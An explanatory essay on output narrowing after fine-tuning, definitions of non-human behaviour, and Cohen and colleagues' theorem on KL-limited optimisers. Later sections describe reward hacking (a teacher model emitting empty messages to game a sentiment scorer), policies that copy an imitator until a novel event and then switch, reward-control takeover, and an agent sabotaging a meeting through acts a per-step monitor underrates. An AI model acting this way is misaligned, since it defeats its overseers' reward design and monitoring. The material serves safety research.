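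The stated probabilities may contribute little to the effect. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers at once, using simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which is not possible across separate requests.

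### Entropy traded for reward

Entropy still falls in reinforcement learning with automatic checks, even though no rater is there to prefer familiar text. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven openly available models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

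An empirical formula, R = −a·e^H + b, relates performance R to entropy H, where a and b are constants fitted for a particular model and task. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling, b − a. A developer who knows the two constants can predict early in a run where performance will level off.

Cui and colleagues also derived how entropy changes during training. The change depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Training raises the logits of tokens that lead to better results than average. If the model already favoured those tokens, it becomes more certain. For example, two options at 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33 nats. Raising the likelier option to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the rarer one to 20% increases it to 0.50. A fairly good model gets its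 rewards mostly from tokens it already favours. In the experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

The formula describes runs without intervention, and it does not show that higher performance requires lower entropy. Cui and colleagues tried limiting updates on the small set of tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for a widely used training library, this beat GRPO, the group-scoring method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion one. So some of the entropy lost in ordinary training does not improve performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also reports that models whose entropy collapsed further were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

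### The favourite number 97

Janus's experiments in 2022 drew many researchers' attention to narrowing in language models. Janus compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, the original GPT-3. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, and many of the tokens in its replies had probabilities above 99%. The replies from davinci varied widely.

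The two models also differed when Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The older model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request often changed the favourite, usually to 33 or 42, and the favourite's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. Some bias would be humanlike, since people are bad at choosing numbers at random, but the model also favoured the highest number when the prompt described the roll of a fair die. Its probabilities were much more even when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, so here too the right prompt could still produce varied answers.

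Janus originally blamed RLHF, including in the post's first title. In November 2022, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew the claim after several sources told Janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. According to a commenter, OpenAI's Jan Leike said those outputs came from a mix of earlier fine-tuned models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have copied their narrowness, but outsiders could not check this.

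Researchers at Conjecture revisited the question in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). They gave the same prompt to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 did not appear. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. They also repeated another of Janus's tests, a story in which the narrator kept walking out early, with the base model, davinci. The narrator did much the same in six of ten completions. That comparison is weak because they ran davinci at a temperature of 0.3, which concentrates any model's output.

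The reply weakened the case against RLHF in particular, but it did not show that RLHF preserves variety. A later addition to the reply cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which showed that RLHF made the model's probabilities less well calibrated. A commenter objected that the reply's measurements covered only next-token entropy, and that anyone who asked text-davinci-003 for a few poems could see that they were all the same kind.

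### Which stage loses the variety?

Kirk and colleagues answered some of these doubts by training their own models. Starting from LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, they compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. For general instructions, they used existing models of the same type. They measured how much outputs varied in wording, meaning and logic (how often outputs contradict each other). Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF substantially reduced diversity among outputs for the same prompt and, on some measures, across different prompts. RLHF models also handled kinds of input absent from training better, so developers faced a trade-off between diversity and generalization. Because the researchers used the supervised model as their baseline, they could not tell how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

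Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity from the base model onwards. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three training stages with different data. The middle stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

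| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity of meaning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. Think lost most of its diversity when it learned to imitate the reasoning of two other models. Instruct started from Think's supervised checkpoint and then trained on answers from a broader set of sources, which raised its diversity from 38% to 62%. So supervised fine-tuning can make a narrow model more diverse if the examples are varied enough. DPO then removed much of the diversity Instruct had regained, and the two versions ended with similar diversity.

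RL-Zero is harder to interpret. It kept 93% of the base model's diversity, although its training had no KL penalty and one might expect severe collapse based on the argument from pure reward maximisation. This may be partly because all correct answers earned equal rewards, which gave the model no reason to prefer one to another. The RL-Zero models also changed less than Think, so they had little occasion to narrow. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right in about 56% of attempts, the RL-Zero versions in 50% to 61%, and Think in 93%.

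Fine-tuning narrowed what the models' stories were about but hardly narrowed their phrasing, which supports the objection to next-token entropy. Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, the 16 stories that the base model wrote for a prompt amounted to 6.9 distinct ones, and Think's to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

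If a base model gives many different wrong answers, fine-tuning that removes them lowers its diversity but improves the model. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by measuring diversity again with the wrong answers excluded. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the fall in diversity on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 38% on a second programming set, between 57% and 64% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

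People often run a model several times and take the most common answer. This kind of voting helps only if the attempts differ, so narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful. In one comparison on algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. Voting over 16 attempts raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception itself.

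Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. Accuracy dropped on the harder tasks and diversity did not recover, so they concluded that developers cannot solve the problem after training. Their test supports only the claim that removing the reasoning doesn't help. The results on requests for lists suggest that other changes to a prompt can help.

### More than a lower temperature

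Lowering the sampling temperature also narrows a model's output. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. When T is below 1, this sharpens the distribution by increasing the ratios between token probabilities without changing their order. If fine-tuning did only this, a higher temperature would undo it.

Janus sampled text-davinci-002's answers about bugs at higher temperatures. At 1.4, the answers hardly changed. At 1.9, they soon degenerated into a jumble of words, although each one followed the usual template until the first nonsensical token.

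Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 senseless ones share the last 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.4, the favourite still has 91%, and the sensible alternatives have 6.5%. At 1.9, the favourite falls to 39%, the senseless tokens rise to 51%, and the sensible alternatives have only 10%. A higher temperature favours the senseless tokens most because there are so many of them and each starts with such a low probability. To restore the original spread, a program would have to identify which of the unlikely tokens make sense.

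The random numbers are more direct evidence. Sharpening preserves order, so a sharpened davinci would still have favoured 42. Janus found that text-davinci-002's order of preference appeared uncorrelated with davinci's, except that 42 was often near the top. Training had therefore raised some numbers above others that the base model ranked at least as high. Janus compared the models by looking at plots, without calculating a correlation, and davinci was probably not the exact model from which OpenAI built text-davinci-002. But code-davinci-002, the likelier parent, gave numbers similar to davinci's, and these also seemed unrelated to the fine-tuned model's.

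Janus also edited an answer partway through and let the model continue at temperature zero. After a small change of wording, the answer returned to almost the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. When Janus inserted a strange sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model accommodated it and then finished with exactly the same final sentence. Another edit led to a different conclusion, stated just as confidently. Janus called these recurring endings "attractors" and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures. A lower temperature acts on one token at a time, so it doesn't explain why different openings lead to the same ending.

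Under a KL penalty, the best policy can both sharpen the starting model's distribution and change which outputs are most likely. If raters prefer familiar text, the formula for the best policy raises the starting model's probability, p(y), to a higher power, which sharpens the distribution. Differences in reward can reverse the order of outputs by probability. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one output earns a reward of 0.75 and another earns 1.0, but the starting model produces the first about seven times as often. The best policy favours the first when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is above 0.132 and the second when it is below. Right-or-wrong rewards change the order only between correct and incorrect answers, and *SAGE* (2026) cites growing evidence that reinforcement learning with such rewards mostly sharpens what a model already does.

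None of this explains the number 97. Janus thought it unlikely that OpenAI's training had rewarded that choice directly, and the cause is still unknown. Plenty of people would also say 97 if asked for a random number, but the same formula would favour an output that hardly anyone would produce, if its reward were high enough to outweigh the starting model's preference for other outputs.

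## What would count as a plan humans would not produce

"Hardly anyone would produce it" is a loose standard. It could mean that people never do it, do it very rarely, could not have found it, or would not understand or endorse it. These definitions give different answers in real cases, including the most famous move a computer has played in Go.

### Things people never do

Under the strictest definition, an outcome leaves the human distribution h only if it is outside the support of h, meaning that people never produce it. This definition fails if a language model stands in for people, because the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ), never returns zero. Only a sampling program that blocks certain tokens can rule a text out, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*. By this definition, no fine-tuned model could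 leave its base model's distribution.

Watching people can't establish that the probability of an action is zero either. If 4,000 employees are late with a Friday report and none of them sets off the fire alarm, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,300 would. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 late employees, none of whom set off the alarm. A probability of zero makes sense for physically impossible actions, such as reading a million pages in an hour, but not for setting off a fire alarm, which anyone can do.

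### Things people rarely do

A threshold is easier to work with. The researcher picks a small number ε and calls an outcome rare if its probability under h is below ε. A policy has departed from the human distribution if it produces rare outcomes much more often than people do. The comparison with people is necessary because many individually rare outcomes can have a high combined probability, so people may produce them often too. A researcher studying jokes may choose a different ε from one studying bank transfers.

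Wu and colleagues use a threshold of this kind to define which problems a model can solve, and the number of attempts limits how low that threshold can be. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in 100,000 and n is 1,000, this probability is about 1%, so the researcher would nearly always see no successes.

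The threshold works for a handful of plans but not for long texts. An ordinary 30-token sentence has a probability of about one in a billion if each token has a probability of one half given the tokens before it. With any fixed ε, every sufficiently long text would count as unhuman. The same problem arises in games. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. By move 21, 99% of opening sequences were historically new. If being unprecedented were enough to put a sequence outside the human distribution, nearly every professional game would leave it early on.

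The researcher can instead compare a text's surprisal with that of texts of the same length that people write in the same situation. The 30-token sentence has a surprisal of 20.8 nats. If human sentences of that length in that situation usually have a surprisal between 15 and 30 nats, 20.8 nats is ordinary, while 90 nats would be unusual.

Surprisal can also be suspiciously low. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a surprisal of 51 nats. But about 95% of the time, the result has a surprisal between 63 and 71 nats, because far more sequences have roughly 60 heads. All heads would therefore be astonishing. A page that repeats one stock phrase may also be unusual because its surprisal is too low.

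These comparisons depend on the reference model. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, under a small model that had learned from R1's outputs. On 2024 AIME problems that the small model could not solve, even after further training, R1's solutions had a perplexity of 1.82 and Sonnet's 8.76, or 0.60 and 2.17 nats per token. The small model's familiarity with R1's way of writing probably explains much of the gap, though Sonnet's mathematics may also have been stranger.

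### Words, steps and plans

Suppose 30% of employees with a late report email to ask for an extension, and there are a million equally likely versions of that email. Each version has a surprisal of 15.0 nats. One employee in 100,000 sets off the fire alarm, and there is only one way to press the button, so that act has a surprisal of 11.5 nats. A researcher who compared individual outputs would rate the alarm as more human than any of the emails.

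The researcher can correct this by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that express the same plan. Asking for an extension then has a surprisal of 1.2 nats, and setting off the alarm still has 11.5. But this requires a rule for deciding which outputs express the same plan, and a broader rule can only raise a plan's probability. If the category is "get out of presenting on Friday", it includes both the extension and the alarm. People often produce plans in that category, so a policy that always sets off the alarm would pass as human.

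A plan can also be one that people would not produce even if each step is ordinary. An AI agent that has to protect a colleague whose report is late could give the meeting room to another team, accept a lunch invitation on the manager's behalf and schedule a software update for the presenter's laptop. Office workers do each of these things every day, but together they prevent the meeting. Suppose each act has a 5% probability in a given week. A monitor that scores the acts separately and adds the results will calculate a surprisal of 9.0 nats. If people combine all three only once in a million weeks, the actual surprisal of the combination is 13.8 nats.

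Even the combination doesn't prove there was a plan. A record of actions shows the sequence but not the reason for it, and a badly organised office could produce the same three acts by accident.

An ordinary plan can also be described in odd wording, so anyone who claims that a model has left the human distribution has to specify whether they mean the wording, the individual steps or the plan as a whole.

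### Move 37

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives a one in 10,000 chance that a player would have used AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. AlphaGo calculated this estimate itself, according to Google Arts & Culture.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo could make such an estimate. The paper describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, so it does not contain the figure for move 37. The team trained a network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move. In positions it had not seen, the move it rated most probable matched the human's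 move 57.0% of the time.

The one in 10,000 figure is a model's estimate for strong online players, not champions. The 57% measures how well the network picks likely moves, so it doesn't show how accurate the network is on very unlikely ones. The estimate is still low, because a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and someone choosing at random would play any particular one about 40 times as often.

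AlphaGo could play a move it considered so unlikely because it used the human probabilities only to guide a search. For each possible move, the search adds the average result of the continuations it has tried to a bonus of

c · P · √T / (1 + N),

where P is the estimated human probability, N is the number of times the search has tried this move, T is the total number of tries in the position and c is a constant. A low P delays the first try. While N is zero, however, the bonus keeps growing with the square root of T, so a long enough search will try even a move that people almost never choose. If the results are good, the search returns to that move more often. AlphaGo plays the move with the most tries.

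Silver and colleagues also trained a second network by reinforcement learning, starting from the one that imitated people. It won more than 80% of its games against the imitator but was worse at suggesting moves for the search to consider. They suggest this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the best one. AlphaGo therefore relied on the variety in human play for candidate moves and on the search to choose among them.

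If ε is slightly above one in 10,000, move 37 is rare by the threshold definition. But so is move 78, which Lee played in the fourth game and which helped him win. Google DeepMind gives it the same chance of one in 10,000. With 250 legal moves, the moves that each have a probability of one in 10,000 or less could together account for up to 2.5% of human choices, so people may play some such move fairly often even though they hardly ever play a particular one. One such move therefore can't show that a program has departed from human play. A researcher would need to find that the program makes moves this rare much more often than people do.

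Google Arts & Culture's material on the match also includes the claim that no experienced player would ever have made move 37, which is stronger than the estimate supports. Every Go player places a stone on every turn, so the move was rare only when described as placing it on that point in that position. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, which he credits to the program's foresight. A well-placed stone can also turn out to be useful in ways that nobody worked out in advance, so the outcome alone does not show how much of the later game AlphaGo had planned.

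### Things people could not find

Another definition counts a plan as a departure if people could not have found it. Move 78 suggests that this is a stricter test than rarity, since Lee found a move that the network had assigned a very low probability of a human playing. Whether people could have found a plan depends on who is looking, for how long and with what tools.

Whether humans would produce a plan depends heavily on how many of them try. If one engineer in a million would find a certain plan in an afternoon, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million engineers working independently would find it. But engineers who learned from the same textbooks are not independent, and may all overlook the same thing. Go players before 2016 had also learned from a shared tradition, and AlphaGo's move 37 went against that tradition.

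Whether humans would produce a plan also depends on their skill and when they lived. *Extra Networks*, a collection of networks for the superhuman Go program KataGo, includes one that predicts the moves of human players at different ranks. Developers can also set it to predict moves in professional games from a particular year. The same move can therefore have different probabilities for a beginner, a professional in 1950 and a professional today.

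Professional Go play changed after AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge each human move and found little improvement from 1950 to 2016, followed by a marked rise in quality. Players also left known sequences earlier. Memorising the computer's moves does not seem to fully explain the rise, because quality also improved among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in later stages of the game, where nearly every position is new. The study compares periods rather than randomly chosen groups of players, so it cannot exclude other causes, though the timing fits the spread of strong Go programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) adds that players seem to improve by observing an AI's reasoning processes.

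Access to better tools can matter more than extra time. Problem 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection of Go problems from the 1700s, is reputed to be the hardest in the world. In 2019, a version of KataGo trained on the problem discovered several key moves that players had not found in about three centuries. A group of human researchers then used such networks to work out much more of the solution. Whether people "could find" the improved solution depends on whether the definition lets them use a computer.

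A usable claim would be narrow, such as that professional players before 2016 would not have found a move during a tournament game without a computer. Researchers can test this claim against game records, but not the broader claim that no human could ever find the move, because someone may find it later.

### Things people would not understand or endorse

People may fail to find a plan and still recognise its merits once they see it, just as they can check a factorisation they could not have worked out. People also produce plans that few of them endorse, such as plans to steal from an employer, which are well within the human distribution.

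Chess provides some evidence that people can understand ideas missing from human play. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers searched the program's internal representations for concepts that another AI agent could learn and that did not appear in human games. They then gave examples to four of the world's best grandmasters, and all four improved on their earlier performance after a limited period of study. Four players are a small sample, and the method looked only for concepts of a simple mathematical form.

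Silver and colleagues describe a smaller case from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui. AlphaGo had predicted a particular reply to one of its moves, but Fan played something else. After the game, Fan said he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted.

People may come to endorse a plan only later, as did the commentators who first thought move 37 was a mistake. A rater with only a minute to judge the move might well have marked it down. RLHF depends on what raters endorse when they judge a plan, so it can discourage a good plan whose merits they can't yet see. Endorsement is therefore separate from human-likeness, and researchers interested in both have to measure each one.

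### When other players expect human moves

AlphaGo won by playing moves that people avoid, but in Diplomacy playing unlike a human can be a handicap, because it is almost impossible to win without cooperating with someone. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for a majority of its 34 supply centres. They all reveal their orders simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

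*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why practising against oneself works better in Go than in cooperative games. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A cooperative game may have many workable conventions, and people use only a few. Programs that invented a language together would almost certainly not arrive at English, so they would be poor partners for an English speaker.

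The team tested this in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one computer agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. A player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so seven equal players would each score 14.3%.

| Agent | Players it practised against | Average score (± one standard error) |
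|---|---|---|
| DORA | copies of itself, with no human data | 13% ± 3 |
| BRBot | imitations of human players | 23% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | copies of itself, some held tightly to human play and some loosely | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | copies of itself, all held fairly tightly to human play | 27% ± 4 |

DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, and Diplodocus-High ranked first. In an earlier study, DORA's method reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of the game, so its low rank among people probably reflects a poor fit with human conventions more than a lack of skill.

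Starting from human play did not solve the problem. Another agent, DNVI, trained in the same way as DORA, except that its networks first learned to imitate people. Both agents diverged from human play as training went on. Against a mixed group of computer agents, DNVI scored 15%, while the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%.

Throughout training, the Diplodocus agents' objective included the same kind of KL penalty as RLHF. The penalty, with strength λ, discouraged them from diverging from a fixed network that imitates human play. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

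The penalty had little direct influence on the moves Diplodocus chose in the tournament. After the first turn, the agents used a λ of 0.0001 for their own choices. At that strength, raising the expected score by a tenth of a percentage point multiplies a move's odds by about 22,000, enough to outweigh a strong human preference for another move. But the agents modelled the other players as more closely tied to human habits. BRBot, which had no penalty on its own moves but trained against imitations of people, also did much better than DORA. Modelling the other players realistically seems to have mattered more than imitating them.

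The differences among BRBot and the two Diplodocus agents are within the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people. A contractor also ended roughly the first 80 games too early. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, which makes it harder to attribute to chance.

Nobody could have told from DORA's individual orders that it had departed from human play. A unit can only hold its position, move, support another unit or transport one across water, and people give all these orders constantly. But a unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has more than 100 trillion combinations to choose from. A supporting order helps only if the other unit does what the player expects. DORA learned to cooperate with copies of itself that followed the same conventions,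 which the people in the tournament did not share.

### Thirty doublings

Behaviour that was extremely rare in the starting model can become typical after fine-tuning, because repeated rewards multiply its odds. Suppose a plan starts at odds of one to a billion and training keeps doubling those odds. They reach about one to a million after ten doublings, about one to a thousand after 20, and roughly even after 30, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Another ten doublings would make them about a thousand to one in the plan's favour.

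The doubling can't begin until the model samples the plan, because the standard update, as described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), scores only sampled outputs. If a plan has a probability of one in a billion, a training run that draws ten million attempts has only about a 1% chance of including it. AlphaGo's search gets around this because it is designed to try unlikely moves, but a language model that simply samples its answers has no such mechanism.

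Rewarding part of the plan makes the whole plan much easier to find. Suppose the plan has three steps, each with a probability of one in 1,000 once the model has taken the steps before it. If only the complete plan earns a reward, the model needs about a billion attempts to find it. If each new step earns a reward, the model finds the first step after about 1,000 attempts, and doubling the odds of that step ten times raises its probability to about one half. The second step then appears about once in 2,000 attempts and, after ten more doublings, the third appears about once in 4,000. The model needs about 7,000 attempts to discover all three steps, plus the training in between. The total number of doublings is still 30. Developers may give such partial rewards on purpose, or they may include easier tasks in which the first step is enough to succeed.

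Training also changes the probability of outputs the model has never sampled, because all outputs depend on the same weights. A model rewarded for a trick in one computer program may become more likely to try it in another. Rewarding similar plans can therefore make a rare plan more likely, although this effect is harder to predict than that of rewarding the plan itself.

The group scoring that DeepSeek used gives a successful attempt a higher score when fewer attempts in its group succeed. In a group of 16, a success scores +3.87 if it is the only one, +1 if eight attempts succeed, and +0.26 if 15 succeed. A single lucky attempt can therefore have a large effect on the next update. But a plan will keep becoming more likely only if the model samples it again, and Wu and colleagues found that this kind of training mostly made existing successes more reliable and seldom added new ones.

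## Behaviour that is both narrow and unhuman

The invented policy that always sets off the fire alarm is both narrow and unhuman. Fine-tuning can make a real model both too, sometimes through narrowing alone. A base model gives small probabilities to many things that people in the same situation would never do, so training that narrows the model may concentrate it on one of them.

### The most likely output

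A model's most likely output can be one that it almost never produces. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, explain this with an example about scientific abstracts. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways to write the abstract of a paper, so each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Suppose also that one training example in a trillion is faulty, and that the faulty examples are split evenly among ten bad texts, such as a blank page. Each bad text then has a probability of one in ten trillion, about 10¹⁷ times that of any good abstract. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would write a good abstract practically every time, yet its ten most likely outputs would all be bad.

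If raters' preference for familiar text sharpened this model by squaring its starting probabilities, the ten bad texts would go from one output in a trillion to more than 99.999% of outputs, although the ranking of outputs would stay the same. An actual training run would probably not have this result, because it would hardly ever sample a one-in-a-trillion output and raters would mark down a blank page. More common faults that raters overlook are a more realistic worry.

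Researchers have found such outputs in real models. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a program that finds the translation with the highest probability under a model. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all those longer than 40 tokens, the most likely translation was empty. The usual method, beam search, extends a limited number of promising partial translations one token at a time. It never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most likely output for more than half of the sentences.

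Yoshida and colleagues ran a similar search on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and found that its most likely reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two fine-tuned versions, probably because their fine-tuning examples always included a full reply. Fine-tuning can therefore also remove unhuman peaks from a base model's distribution. When LLaMA's most likely reply was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single right answer. This fits the example of the abstracts, because the model doesn't have to divide probability among many good replies when a question has only one.

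Concentration can also make text better. In another example from the same paper, a model learns from 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Its stories contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none (the paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ appears to be a slip). But the most likely stories have no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Whether concentration improves or ruins a model depends on the base model's most likely outputs.

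### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues consider a system that optimises for reward under a limit on its KL divergence from a base policy, which has learned to imitate people whom the developers trust. They argue that a capable optimiser could find acts much more harmful than producing a blank page among those to which the base policy still assigns some probability.

The argument starts with unfamiliar situations, where a good predictor has too little evidence to rule out acts that people would never take. The predictor should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, because it prefers simple explanations of what it has seen.

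The optimiser can then select one of these acts and make it common. This change counts against the KL limit according to how unlikely the act is under the imitator, even if the act is much rarer among people. Finally, policies that earn close to the maximum reward may be simple, meaning that a short computer program can specify them. If so, the imitator assigns some probability to the same policies that the optimiser selects for.

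Cohen and colleagues also assume that such policies are dangerous. A reward function usually captures only part of what its designers want, and a clever enough system might get the most reward by taking control of the reward itself. An imitator could assign this behaviour some probability even if no person had ever behaved this way or considered it.

### Two small distances and a large one

On a map, two towns that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. This is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it, as the earlier example from Cohen and colleagues showed. A policy π can be near the base model p, and people's behaviour h can also be near p, while π is far from h. The following identity shows how:

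KL(π‖h) = KL(π‖p) + Σ π(x) log(p(x)/h(x)).

Developers who penalise divergence from the base model control only the first term on the right. The second term is large when the policy favours acts that the base model gives too much probability. Pretraining does little to correct these errors, because it minimises KL(h‖p), an average over what people do. An act that people hardly ever take barely affects that average.

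Suppose people take an action one time in a billion, while the base model gives it a probability of one in a hundred. This error adds only about 0.01 nats to KL(h‖p). A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model but 20.7 nats from people.

### The theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove their main result for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could be generating people's actions. It starts by giving each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. As data comes in, it shifts weight towards the programs that predict people's actions best. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

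Their Theorem 1 applies when an event happens for the first time. For any level of reward below the highest that the imitator's forecasts allow, there is a policy with an expected reward above that level and a limited KL divergence from the imitator, counted over the policy's entire future. The limit depends on how long a program must be to compute the reward, recognise the event and calculate a number from the chosen level and the history so far. It doesn't depend on how long the policy runs, how many human actions the imitator has observed or how well the people behaved.

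The proof adds a clause to each program that the imitator considers. The new program behaves exactly like the old one until the event happens, then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it. The clause adds a fixed number of bits, so the new program starts with a fixed fraction of the old one's weight. Both programs make identical predictions until the event, so data from before it cannot change the ratio of their weights. When the event happens, the programs with the clause therefore still have a guaranteed share of the total weight, and the imitator gives the high-reward policy at least that much probability.

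If the clause took 30 bits, this share would be at least one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, and switching to the high-reward policy would require at most 20.8 nats. A real clause might be much longer, and each extra bit would raise that maximum by about 0.69 nats. Cohen and colleagues expect the constant part of the clause to be small but do not calculate it, so a developer cannot use the theorem to work out what limit would be safe for a particular system.

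More data helps an imitator only by making the remaining first-time events more complicated, so that describing them takes a longer clause. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in your life last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The passage of time alone supplies such events, because every moment is new and some distant moments, such as the trillionth step, are easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues also point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

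A policy could also copy the imitator exactly until such an event. KL divergence adds up over time, and exact copying adds none, so the policy would still have its full allowance when the event occurred. Until then, a developer watching the policy would see only what the imitator usually does.

The theorem proves that these policies exist within the limit. It does not prove that training would find one or that they are harmful. The claim that they are harmful depends on the separate assumption about near-maximum reward.

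### The silent teacher

To see whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral. The fine-tuned policy wrote the teacher's lines and the unchanged base model wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, a small model called DistilBERT scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the policy's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

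They first tried the usual fixed penalty for each token but could not find a workable strength. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They therefore designed the network to keep the total KL divergence over a conversation within a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They did three training runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because it earned much less reward than the others.

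With 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce empty messages, and the student then replied with empty messages too. DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, which scores 0.5. A cheerful reply scores higher, but empty replies take up so little space that many more fit into a conversation. Forty empty replies would score 20 in total, while ten replies that each scored 0.9 would total 9. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher could not change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all 10 to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

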